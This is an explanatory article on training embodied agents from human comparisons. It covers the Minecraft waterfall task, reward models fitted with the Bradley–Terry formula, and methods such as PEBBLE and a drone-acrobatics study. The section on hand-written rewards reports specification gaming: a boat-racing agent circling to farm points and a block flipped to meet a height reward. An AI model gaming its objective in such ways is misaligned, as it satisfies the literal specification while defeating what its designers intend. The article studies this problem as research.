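# Training embodied agents on human comparisons to pursue fuzzy goals such as aesthetic quality

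## What is a fuzzy goal, and why ask people to compare behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial system towards a goal that people can judge but cannot write down as a scoring rule. In its most common form, people compare two samples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their picks, and training then pushes the system towards behaviour that the network scores highly. RLHF is best known for helping to train chatbots, but researchers also use it on embodied agents, which perceive and act step by step in a physical or simulated world, such as robots, drones and video game characters. For these agents, the goal may be a graceful movement or a beautiful view.

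Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a contest built around goals of this kind. It takes place in Minecraft, a game in which players dig, build and explore in a world of blocks. In one of its four tasks, MakeWaterfall, the agent starts in the mountains with two buckets of water, a pickaxe, a shovel and 20 blocks of cobblestone. According to *MakeWaterfall*, the task page on AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, the agent should "build a beautiful waterfall and then reposition itself to take a scenic ..." of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent throws a snowball, and whatever it is facing at that moment counts as the picture. It is hard to see how a program could score the beauty of the result.

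Reinforcement learning in its standard form needs a numerical reward. At each step, twenty times a second, the agent (the thing that acts) receives an observation, here the image that a player would see on the screen, and responds with an action, here some key presses and a mouse movement. The policy is the function that chooses the action from the observation, nowadays usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start in the mountains to the picture. (The documentation of MineRL, the software that connects agents to Minecraft, caps an episode of this task at 6,000 steps, which is five minutes.) The agent receives a reward after each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total over an episode. The reward can be zero at almost every step and nonzero only at the end. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human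 Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward alone determines what counts as a good action. Beauty therefore plays no part in training if the reward leaves it out.

### What a program can check and what it cannot

A program could check only part of the MakeWaterfall task. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the 2022 round of the contest, reproduces the form that human judges filled in after watching videos of two players. Judges answered yes or no to whether the player created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at a waterfall that a player had built. A program with access to the game's internal state could check the first easily and the second with some effort. The judges also had to say which player chose the better location and which took the better picture, and there is no checklist for either question.

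The last two questions mix fuzzy but widely shared standards with personal taste. Few people would dispute that the whole waterfall should be in the frame, that no hillside should block it, and that the camera should not be pressed against bare rock. Whether the waterfall is beautiful is a matter of taste. For example, one judge likes a thin drop off a cliff, while another likes a broad sheet of water over terraces. The line between shared standards and taste is blurry, and the form does not separate them, but the distinction affects what a learned score could get right. Where standards are shared, there is something close to a correct answer, and much of the disagreement between judges is noise that more judges would average out. On matters of taste, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function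 might not exist, since the only standard is a set of subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. A score fitted to those preferences can only match the people who gave them.

A fuzzy goal is one that people can recognise when it is met but cannot state as a program that scores behaviour. MakeWaterfall is a fuzzy goal, even though part of it is checkable. Success on the checkable part is a poor guide to success on the rest. Milani and colleagues found that one 2022 entry created waterfalls at nearly the human rate but still did badly on location and picture.

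### What goes wrong with a hand-written reward

Suppose a programmer rewards a proxy for beauty, such as the share of the final image that falling water covers. An agent could earn the maximum reward by walking up to any waterfall until it fills the view. This example is hypothetical, but the problem is common. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples.

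The most famous example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score. Players earn points by hitting targets, but get nothing directly for progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go along with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

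The learning algorithm worked correctly here, and a better one would not have helped. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a stronger algorithm can even make things worse, because it finds intricate loopholes that a weak one would miss. Fixing the reward is also harder than it looks, because it is easy to forget a condition. In a Lego task they discuss, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. A fuller rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one.

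Still, both of these goals were checkable. Once the designers had seen the failure, they could in principle write a better rule for a finished race or a stacked block. There is no such rule for a beautiful waterfall, so any hand-written reward remains a stand-in, and training will push the agent to exploit whatever it leaves out. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the problem arises because training treats the reward as the full definition of the best behaviour in every possible situation, when it is really one piece of possibly flawed evidence about what the designer wants. The natural response is to collect other kinds of evidence from people.

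### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

Writing a reward by hand requires the designer to foresee every outcome that matters. Demonstrations instead require someone who can do the task. That person plays while software records the images and key presses, and imitation learning trains the policy to copy them. This is possible for MakeWaterfall because many people can play Minecraft. Milani and colleagues collected 4,230 videos of people doing the task, averaging 84 seconds each.

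Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains the policy to predict the player's next action from what is on the screen. This is a weakness on this task, because most of those actions are walking and climbing, and pouring the water takes only an instant. Shah and colleagues reported in their proposal that the organisers' own cloned agent therefore learned to go near waterfalls but did not typically create any. The agent also had no memory, and AIcrowd noted on the contest page that an agent of this type can hardly tell whether a waterfall it sees is natural or one it made. Kaufmann and colleagues add the more general limits that imitation struggles to outperform the demonstrator and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

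People cannot always demonstrate the behaviour they want from a robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. Most people could not steer such a robot through a backflip joint by joint in real time, but they could watch two attempts and tell which came closer to a backflip. Demonstrating requires skill with the controls as well as knowledge of the goal, while comparing attempts requires only knowledge of the goal. The judge must still be able to see what matters, which a short recording from one camera angle may not show.

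In the backflip task, human judgement replaces a demonstration that nobody can provide. MakeWaterfall already has demonstrations, so judgement would instead help the agent do better than a mediocre copy of them.

People find it hard to score behaviour consistently with numbers. A judge who gives the first waterfall six out of ten has to remember, two hundred waterfalls later, what a six looked like, and by then the agent may have improved so much that the old six looks like a three. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a rating of a single example has no anchor, so consistency depends entirely on the person, and people tend to rate against the agent's current level without meaning to. Having a person give the reward directly at every step is also infeasible, because these systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

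To compare two examples, a person only has to say which is better, using each as a reference point for the other. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what they preferred. The judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They typically took three to five seconds per pair, and could also say that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them.

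One drawback of comparisons is that each answer carries very little information. A network fitted to such answers can learn to favour something that merely accompanies what the judges liked, a risk that Kaufmann and colleagues discuss as causal confusion. A comparison is also purely relative, so a player can win without finishing the task. One BASALT judge chose the right player over the left, writing that the left one could not even climb the mountainside, while the right one had not finished the task but at least seemed able to move around.

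People can also give feedback by marking a single action as good or bad, sketching a curve of how well the agent is doing while a video plays, commenting in words, or correcting an attempt ("you should have made a waterfall at this point", in the example on the contest page). AIcrowd suggested using demonstrations to get an agent started, comparisons to improve it generally, and corrections to fix specific faults. Starting with demonstrations makes sense, since comparing two agents that both spin around at random would teach very little.

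### The training loop

RLHF with comparisons runs as a loop. In the version of Christiano and colleagues, software records the policy acting in its world. The system picks pairs of short clips (papers usually call them trajectory segments) from the recordings, and a judge says which clip in each pair is better. These answers train the reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour numerically, so that preferred clips tend to score higher. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise the score, called the learned reward, exactly as it would with a hand-written reward. The judge compares some of the changed policy's behaviour, which retrains the reward model. These new comparisons are needed because the policy drifts into behaviour that was not in the early clips, where the model's scores are guesses.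 The reward model saves labour, since the judges gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's experience and the model scored the rest. Robotics papers often call the same procedure preference-based reinforcement learning.

### Training an agent and ranking finished ones

BASALT also used human comparisons, but to rank finished agents rather than to train them. The organisers ran the agents in test worlds, showed a judge videos of two agents and asked which had done the task better. They turned thousands of these judgements into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each competitor's skill, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from pairwise matches. Teams could train their agents however they liked, but none of the three prize-winning agents of 2021 that Shah and colleagues describe had learned from human comparisons.

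A stable ranking in such a table is good evidence that judges, taken together, can order attempts at a fuzzy task. It doesn't show whether an agent can get better at the task by training on their answers, which is a harder question because training can amplify errors in the judgements. If judges overrate confident movement, for example, some agents will rank a few places too high. When an agent is trained on those judgements, the same bias becomes part of the learned reward, and the policy keeps shifting towards confident movement for as long as training lasts.

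The judges also see very different things. For the 2022 ranking, judges with at least five hours of Minecraft experience watched whole attempts, answered detailed questions and justified their verdict in writing. Milani and colleagues report that a single MakeWaterfall comparison took about five minutes on average. The training clips used by Christiano and colleagues lasted one to two seconds, which is long enough to see whether a leg swings smoothly but too short to see whether the agent built the waterfall in the final picture.

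## How do comparisons become a reward an agent can pursue?

Reinforcement learning needs a number at every step, but a judge who compares two clips only picks the better one. The 2017 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues converts these choices into numbers by treating each one as evidence about a hidden score. Much later work on embodied agents follows the same outline. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), for example, uses the same formula and loss, and refits the reward model whenever new comparisons come in.

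### Three processes at once

The three parts of the training loop run at the same time. The policy trains on the reward model's current scores while the judge compares pairs of clips and the system refits the reward model to the judge's answers so far. Each new version of the reward model replaces the old one while the policy is still training.

The reward model keeps changing while the policy trains, so Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning methods that tolerate a shifting reward. On the robot tasks, they also tuned a bonus for varied actions so that the policy would not stop exploring too early.

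The reward model's scores are meaningless at first, so the judge starts by comparing clips of an untrained policy moving at random. On the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. On the Atari video games, the researchers collected 500 comparisons this way and trained the reward model on them before the policy began to learn, because a policy trained on meaningless scores can permanently learn bad behavior. The rate of comparisons then falls by about half each time the length of training doubles. The later comparisons still matter, because when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, training sometimes produced bizarre behavior, such as endless rallies in Pong.

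"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which was hidden from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, although the runs were less stable. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents learned a good deal on most of the seven Atari games, but on several they scored well below agents trained on the true reward.

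### From scores to probabilities

The reward model takes the observation and the action at one step and returns a score. Adding up the scores of all the steps in a clip gives the clip's total. Call the totals of the two clips R₁ and R₂. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns them into the probability that the judge prefers the first clip:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

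Here exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 1 as the first total's lead over the second grows. Chess ratings work similarly, with a gap in rating points corresponding to a probability of winning.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that these probabilities agree with what judges answered. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

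loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(first preferred) + μ₂ log P(second preferred) ]

The sum Σ runs over all recorded comparisons, and log is the natural logarithm. The values of μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the judge chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the judge chose the second, and one half each for a tie. If the judge could not compare the clips, the algorithm discards the comparison.

If two clips have predicted totals of 2.0 and 1.0, the formula gives a probability of 0.731 that the judge prefers the first. Christiano and colleagues also allow for a 10 percent chance that the judge picks uniformly at random, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. If the judge chooses the first clip, the loss is −log 0.708 = 0.345. If the judge chooses the second, it is −log 0.292 = 1.231. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.788, and fitting pulls the predicted totals together until the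 loss reaches its minimum of 0.693.

The allowance for random answers matters most when the clips' totals are far apart. Suppose the totals differ by 10 and the judge hits the wrong key. Without the allowance, the loss on that answer would be about 10, and that one mistake would change the reward model a lot. With the allowance, the loss cannot exceed 3.0. The allowance assumes that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is.

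When an answer contradicts the prediction, training raises the chosen clip's scores and lowers the other clip's. Because one network scores everything, the change also affects the scores of similar behaviour. A few hundred answers can therefore produce scores for behaviour that nobody has watched, though mistakes in what the network has learned spread in the same way.

The formula extends beyond pairs. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) treats feedback as a partial ranking and models each item as the winner of a contest against everything ranked below it. Demonstrations can then train the same reward model, because a good demonstration ranks above whatever the agent does and a failed one ranks below it. With synthetic feedback, this method beat the usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards.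 It would suit MakeWaterfall, which has thousands of human recordings, but ranking those recordings above the agent's attempts would be wrong once the agent built better waterfalls than the weaker players did.

### Which pairs to show

Judges' time is limited, so it helps to ask them about pairs where the reward model cannot already predict their choice. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a separate random resample of the comparisons. They rescaled the models' scores to a common range and trained the policy on the average. To choose comparisons, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the judge's choice, and sent the judge the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

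Disagreement between models is different from all of them predicting a near tie. If all three give a probability of 0.5, the clips may be equally good, and the judge's answer would add little information. If they give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the existing answers don't settle which clip is better, and a new answer will contradict at least one model's prediction.

The researchers called the method a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. One plausible reason is that models disagree most about strange clips, which may be hard to judge or unlike anything the policy will do later. Ideally, the method would estimate how much each answer would improve the final behaviour, but that is much harder to compute.

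Another option is to let the judge choose which behaviours to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that shows the user all sampled behaviours in a tree, grouped by similarity of movement. The user picks two groups and says which is closer to the goal, so one answer yields many comparisons. In a simulation study on six robot tasks, this raised the final policies' returns by 69 percent over standard pairwise comparison. In a separate evaluation with experts, the interface gathered 87 percent more preferences. Such an overview seems especially useful for a fuzzy goal, since people may not know what they like until they have seen the range of possibilities. But if a group contains both good and bad examples, one hasty verdict can mislabel many pairs.

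### Clips against frames, comparisons against scores

Comparing single frames makes poor use of the judge's time. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons of single frames than of clips to get the same results. The judge needs a few moments to work out what is going on, whatever the clip's length, and beyond that, viewing time grows roughly linearly with length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this initial time no longer dominated, which was 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 for Atari.

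The researchers also tested whether comparisons work less well than numerical scores. They replaced the human judge with a program that had access to the true reward. In one condition the program picked the clip with the higher total, and in the other it gave the reward model the exact total to reproduce. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, which involve continuous control of joints, even though an exact total contains more information. This is probably because rewards in those tasks vary greatly in size, so a network trained to reproduce them mostly learns to fit the large ones. On Atari, the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, which removed that difficulty. There, the two kinds of feedback gave clearly different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

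Because a program gave the answers, this test measures only how well a network can fit each kind of feedback. It leaves out the drift and inconsistency of human scores, which were the main reason for using comparisons. With human judges, scores would presumably do worse than they did here.

### What equal-length clips leave undetermined

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step. If the clips are 30 steps long, adding c to each step raises both totals by 30c, which leaves the difference between them, the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores so that their average was zero.

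The choice of constant is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, because all attempts gain or lose the same amount. It matters if the agent's behaviour determines when the attempt ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so its best plan is to get there quickly. A reward with two points added to every step fits the same comparisons equally well, but the agent's best plan is then to avoid the goal forever.

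MakeWaterfall has this problem, because the agent ends the attempt by taking the picture. Suppose a good picture is worth 50 and a good attempt takes 2,000 steps, and the reward model happens to give every ordinary step 0.1. The good attempt totals 250. Wandering around until the cap of 6,000 steps totals 600, so training favours an agent that never takes the picture. Now subtract 0.2 from every step. The good attempt totals about −150, and throwing the snowball at bare rock on the first step is better, at about zero. In this example the waterfall wins only if an ordinary step is worth between −0.025 and +0.0125, and no number of equal-length comparisons will keep the reward model inside that range. (Discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight, softens the problem without removing it.)

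Christiano and colleagues avoided the issue by removing variable-length episodes. In the original robot tasks, an episode ended when the robot fell over. They replaced that ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and they hid the ends of Atari games from the agent. They gave a different reason for these changes, which was that ending an episode when the robot falls reveals to the agent that falling matters, even if no judge has said so. Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant partly explains why fixed-length episodes are so common in this field.

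A designer could do the same for MakeWaterfall by running every attempt for the full five minutes and ignoring everything after the first snowball. Knox and colleagues propose keeping the natural ending, but treating the time after it as further steps with zero reward and including clips that run past the end among the comparisons. A clip that finishes after 10 of its 30 steps then gains 10c while the clip it is compared with gains 30c, so the constant no longer cancels. In their grid worlds with natural endings, the summed-reward model did extremely badly without this remedy, with both human and synthetic preferences.

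Comparisons also don't show which moment in a clip earned the judge's approval. A five-step clip has the same total whether each step is worth one point or the third step is worth five and the rest nothing. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this ambiguity harms learning, because the judges' answers constrain only the totals over whole clips, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of single steps.

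PAWS uses the learned scores only on whole clips. It fits an advantage function, which rates an action against the best one available, to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. It then sums the advantages over each recorded clip and trains the policy to imitate the clips, with exponentially more weight on those with high totals. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons each, PAWS succeeded in 78 percent of attempts on average. Using the same kind of function step by step gave 63 to 67 percent, depending on the network. The drop probably comes from applying scores learned from whole clips to shorter pieces, because shortening the pieces used for the update from 64 steps to 8, with the advantage function fixed, lowered success from 78 to 64 percent.

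Most of the judgements in these experiments came from a trained expert policy. In a small test, ten people each made 50 comparisons on two of the tasks. PAWS clearly outperformed the other methods at opening a door, but the difference at pressing a button was within the margin of error. PAWS also gives every action in a clip the same weight, which is a drawback for scenic pictures. If an agent walks clumsily for most of a clip and then frames the waterfall perfectly, PAWS reinforces the clumsy walking along with the framing.

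### Is a clip worth the sum of its steps?

The formula assumes that each step has its own value and that a clip's value is the sum of the values of its steps. This assumption is natural for a robot that should run fast, since each moment of fast running is good by itself. It fits less naturally when the goal is a well-composed final picture.

A sum of per-step rewards can represent a goal that depends on a single moment. The reward model could give a high score to the step on which the agent throws the snowball, if the view is good, and zero to every other step. But judges would rarely see that step. Human attempts at MakeWaterfall last 84 seconds on average, or 56 clips of 1.5 seconds, and only one of those clips shows the final picture. If the system drew clips at random, it would pair two final pictures about once in 3,000 comparisons. If a designer sent judges only the endings, the reward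 model would learn about the pictures but not about the climbing and building that lead up to them, and the policy would get only one useful reward value per attempt.

A more basic limit is that the score depends only on the current observation and action. The image may not show whether the agent built the waterfall or found it, so both cases could get the same score even though only building it completes the task. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a network with memory could make the reward depend on the whole sequence of observations, and their Atari model did use the last four frames. The Preference Transformer, a reward model from 2023, goes further by letting a step's score depend on earlier steps in the clip.

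In the experiments of Taranovic and colleagues, the Preference Transformer averaged 73.5 percent success with 500 comparisons, against 70.7 percent for a more conventional baseline. Pressing buttons and opening doors hardly require memory of earlier events, so this small gain is weak evidence either way about whether memory would help with waterfalls. A reward that depends on earlier events also needs clips long enough to include them. For the reward model to learn that the agent's own waterfalls count and natural ones don't, the judge would have to watch the water being poured as well as see the picture, which would take many times as long per answer.

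### Judging by where a clip is heading

People may judge a clip by where it is heading rather than by adding up what happens in it. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving at high speed. In one, the car drives towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes an almost certain crash with a scrape. Only the second car has been damaged, so the first clip has the higher summed reward. Most people would presumably prefer the second, because the first car is heading for a crash.

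Christiano and colleagues gave their judges instructions that work against this tendency. They told judges to choose the clip in which "better things happen", to consider only events they saw, and on Atari to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. In effect, they asked people to behave as the formula assumes.

Knox and colleagues change the formula instead. They assume that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the amount by which the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. In a world without chance events,

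regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the reward collected during the clip, and V is the total that perfect play would earn from a given point onwards. Imagine that from where the agent stands, perfect play would lead to a picture worth 60. In one clip the agent carries its water up to a good cliff, and a picture worth 60 is still possible at the end. Its regret is zero. In another it wastes its water in a pit, and the best picture still possible is worth 20. Its regret is 40. Neither clip contains any reward, so the summed-reward model would treat them as equal, but a judge who understood the task would not.

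To test the two models on people, the researchers taught 50 online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and collected 1,812 preferences from them. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The regret model assigned a typical probability of about 57 percent to the answers people chose, and summed reward about 54 percent. The improvement is modest, and both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few comparisons, but both models did well with many.

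The workers had learned exactly what each event in the game was worth, in dollars, before they compared anything. To judge regret for a beautiful waterfall, a person would have to imagine the best waterfall the agent could still build from where it stands, which takes experience of Minecraft as well as taste. The model also requires a lot of computation for complex tasks, because V depends on the reward being learned and must be recomputed as that reward changes.

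*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the summed-reward formula has worked so well, even if regret describes people better. When people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes summed reward, the network learns an approximation of the advantage function. Using this function as a reward is a mistake, but it often helps. If the estimate is exact, the best behaviour stays the same and the policy learns faster, because each step's score already reflects its long-term consequences.

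The estimate is never exact, however, and its errors bring back the problem of the undetermined constant. If some loop, such as walking in a circle, has a positive total, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating it and will not finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even where it should carry on. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in only 75, and this rule correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The paper warns that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode remains frequent, which would matter in a task like MakeWaterfall.

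### Learning without a separate reward model

If the network learns something close to an advantage function, a separate reward model may be unnecessary. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) contrasts the traditional two-stage approach, which fits a reward and then trains the policy on it, with methods that adjust the policy directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known example for language models, and contrastive preference learning (CPL) applies a similar idea to sequences of actions.

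CPL keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score of each step with the logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the action taken. Fitting the formula to the comparisons then makes the actions in preferred clips more likely and those in rejected clips less likely. CPL has no reinforcement learning stage. It also removes the undetermined constant, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one.

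The drawback is that this leaves nothing to score new behaviour. With a reward model, the policy can try thousands of variations that no judge has seen and keep those that score well. A policy trained directly on recorded clips depends much more on what the recordings contain. In tests that used only recorded clips, Taranovic and colleagues found CPL weak when comparisons were few. With 50 comparisons per task, it averaged 43 percent success, below the 46 percent of plain behavioural cloning. With 500, it reached 68 percent, against 57 percent for cloning. PAWS falls between the two approaches. It has no reward model, but it still fits a scoring function to the comparisons before updating the policy.

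*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) moves the learning to an earlier stage. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on preferences from many related tasks so that the resulting policy can adapt to a new task from a few comparisons. This would be useful for learning personal taste, because a user could show the agent a few examples of preferred waterfalls instead of answering hundreds of questions. However, its experiments use synthetic preferences generated from a hidden reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, and real taste may be less orderly.

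Summed reward and regret both assume that the judge's choices reflect a single scale. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, show how this assumption can fail even for one consistent judge. For example, a judge might prefer whichever waterfall is better on two of three features: location, flow of water and framing. Waterfall A has the best location, the worst flow and the second-best framing. B is second on location, first on flow and last on framing. C is last on location, second on flow and first on framing. The judge therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so a Bradley–Terry model fits it best by giving all three waterfalls the same score and predicting even odds for every comparison. Pooling several judges' answers can also produce a cycle.

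Colaço Carr and colleagues drop the single score and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. They prove that such a policy exists under standard conditions, and that finding it exactly is in the same broad complexity class as solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The policy can choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. For the three waterfalls, if the judge's preferences are equally strong, it builds each one a third of the time.

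## Can comparisons teach a style of movement that is hard to write down?

Human comparisons can teach an agent a goal that already has a written reward, even when that reward is hidden from the agent. Christiano and colleagues also tried comparisons on three goals that had no written reward. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In the Atari racing game Enduro, where the normal aim is to overtake other cars, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to drive alongside them instead. It stayed almost exactly level with them for a substantial part of the episode, though changes in the background confused it.

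The backflip is the only one of the three with a rival. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, describes a second backflip, trained on a reward that the team spent two hours writing. They found it "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on comparisons. In words, their formula was:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

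Joint effort is each joint's action multiplied by its speed, summed over three joints. An agent scores well on this reward by spinning backwards fast while high in the air. The formula has no term for the landing or for the robot's posture during the flip, so a clumsy flip can score as well as a graceful one. A backflip is only partly a fuzzy goal, because a programmer could write down enough of it to make the robot flip, and the human comparisons then made the flip more graceful.

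It is hard to know how much elegance the comparisons added. The researchers gave the feedback on all three behaviours themselves, the evidence is video, and no outside viewers compared the two backflips in a blind test. The saving in time is also narrower than it sounds, because the hour covers only the judge's work and not the robot's roughly 70 hours of simulated experience.

### What human judges lose and what they add

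On the tasks with a known reward, human comparisons worked well for the simulated robots and less reliably on Atari. To measure how much is lost by asking people, Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with those of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On Atari, training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40 percent fewer answers from the program. The researchers attribute the gap to mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace at which contractors worked.

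People sometimes did better than the program. For Ant, a four-legged robot, judges were told to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, and the robot learned faster from the resulting reward than from the program's answers. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In Enduro, random exploration so rarely leads to passing a car that ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to get started. The judges rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent beat one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm.

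Each result using human judgements comes from a single run, and one of the researchers stood in for the contractors on two of the eight robot tasks. Leike, Martic and Legg are blunter about Atari than the paper is, writing in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the method failed to work at all in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout. Still, the judgements were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

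### PEBBLE: explore first, relabel later

The 2017 procedure wastes the judge's time in two ways. At the start, the judge has to say which of two random twitches is closer to a walk. The policy also learns only from fresh attempts, because an outdated reward model scored the older ones, so it needs a lot of experience and the judge has to supervise for longer.

*PEBBLE* (2021) addresses both. Before the judge answers any questions, the policy trains for 10,000 steps on a reward for novelty. The reward for each state the robot reaches (its joint positions and speeds, for example) is the distance to one of the nearest states it has already visited. A robot that keeps finding new states moves in more varied and coherent ways, so the judge's first answers concern real differences in behaviour.

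After this stage, the software stores all of the robot's experience. Whenever new answers change the reward model, it rescores all of that experience so the policy can learn from old attempts using the current reward model. On a four-legged walking task, this relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration stage improved it further.

PEBBLE agents trained with 1,400 answers from a program did as well on three locomotion tasks as agents that used the same learning algorithm with the true reward. The researchers also rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and called it Preference PPO. Even with up to 2,100 answers, it did worse than ordinary PPO with the true reward.

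The researchers then acted as judges themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and Hopper to do a backflip with 50. They could also choose which leg the robot waved or which way a movement turned, so the behaviour did not depend only on what the robot happened to find. The backflip took one-eighteenth as many comparisons as the 2017 one, but nobody tested whether the two were equally good.

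PEBBLE also supplies a clean example of a hand-written reward that misses the style of a movement. A simulated two-legged walker trained on its benchmark's reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, the researchers trained it to walk on both legs in a more natural way. (The 2017 researchers had deliberately taught Half-Cheetah to run on one leg. Whether such a gait is a fault or the goal depends entirely on what the judge wants.)

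### A drone that learned to loop

These robots existed only in simulation. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, researchers at the University of Zurich trained a policy in simulation and then flew it on a real 220-gram drone. Their main manoeuvre was the powerloop, a vertical circle that the drone flew repeatedly. The policy receives the drone's position, speed, orientation and rate of turn, and sets the total thrust and the rotation rates 50 times a second.

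The researchers first wrote a shaped reward, which gives credit for partial progress. It rewards speed along a target circle, penalises distance from the circle's plane, and slightly penalises jerky commands. They used this reward to train a reference policy and generate synthetic comparisons.

Their baseline was Preference PPO, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Their own method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), replaces that formula with one that takes uncertainty into account. Five networks score every step. REC averages their scores and uses the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty. If m₁ and m₂ are the average totals of two clips, and s₁ and s₂ are the uncertainties of those totals, then

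P(first preferred) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the first clip leads by 1 and the combined uncertainty (the square root) is also 1, the probability is 84 percent. If the combined uncertainty is 4, the same lead gives only 60 percent.

REC also gives the policy a random bonus where the networks disagree, which pushes it to try behaviour whose score is still uncertain. Before each refit, REC resets the network that did worst on the newest answers, so that the five do not all drift towards the same predictions.

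With 1,000 synthetic comparisons and three runs per method, the best rewards on the powerloop were as follows.

| Method | Mean best reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the shaped reward | 432.4 | 190.8 |
| Preference PPO | 238.9 | 157.5 |
| Preference PPO with the new formula | 281.0 | 187.4 |
| The same, with the bonus | 153.9 | 174.2 |
| The same, with resetting (full REC) | 382.4 | 80.8 |

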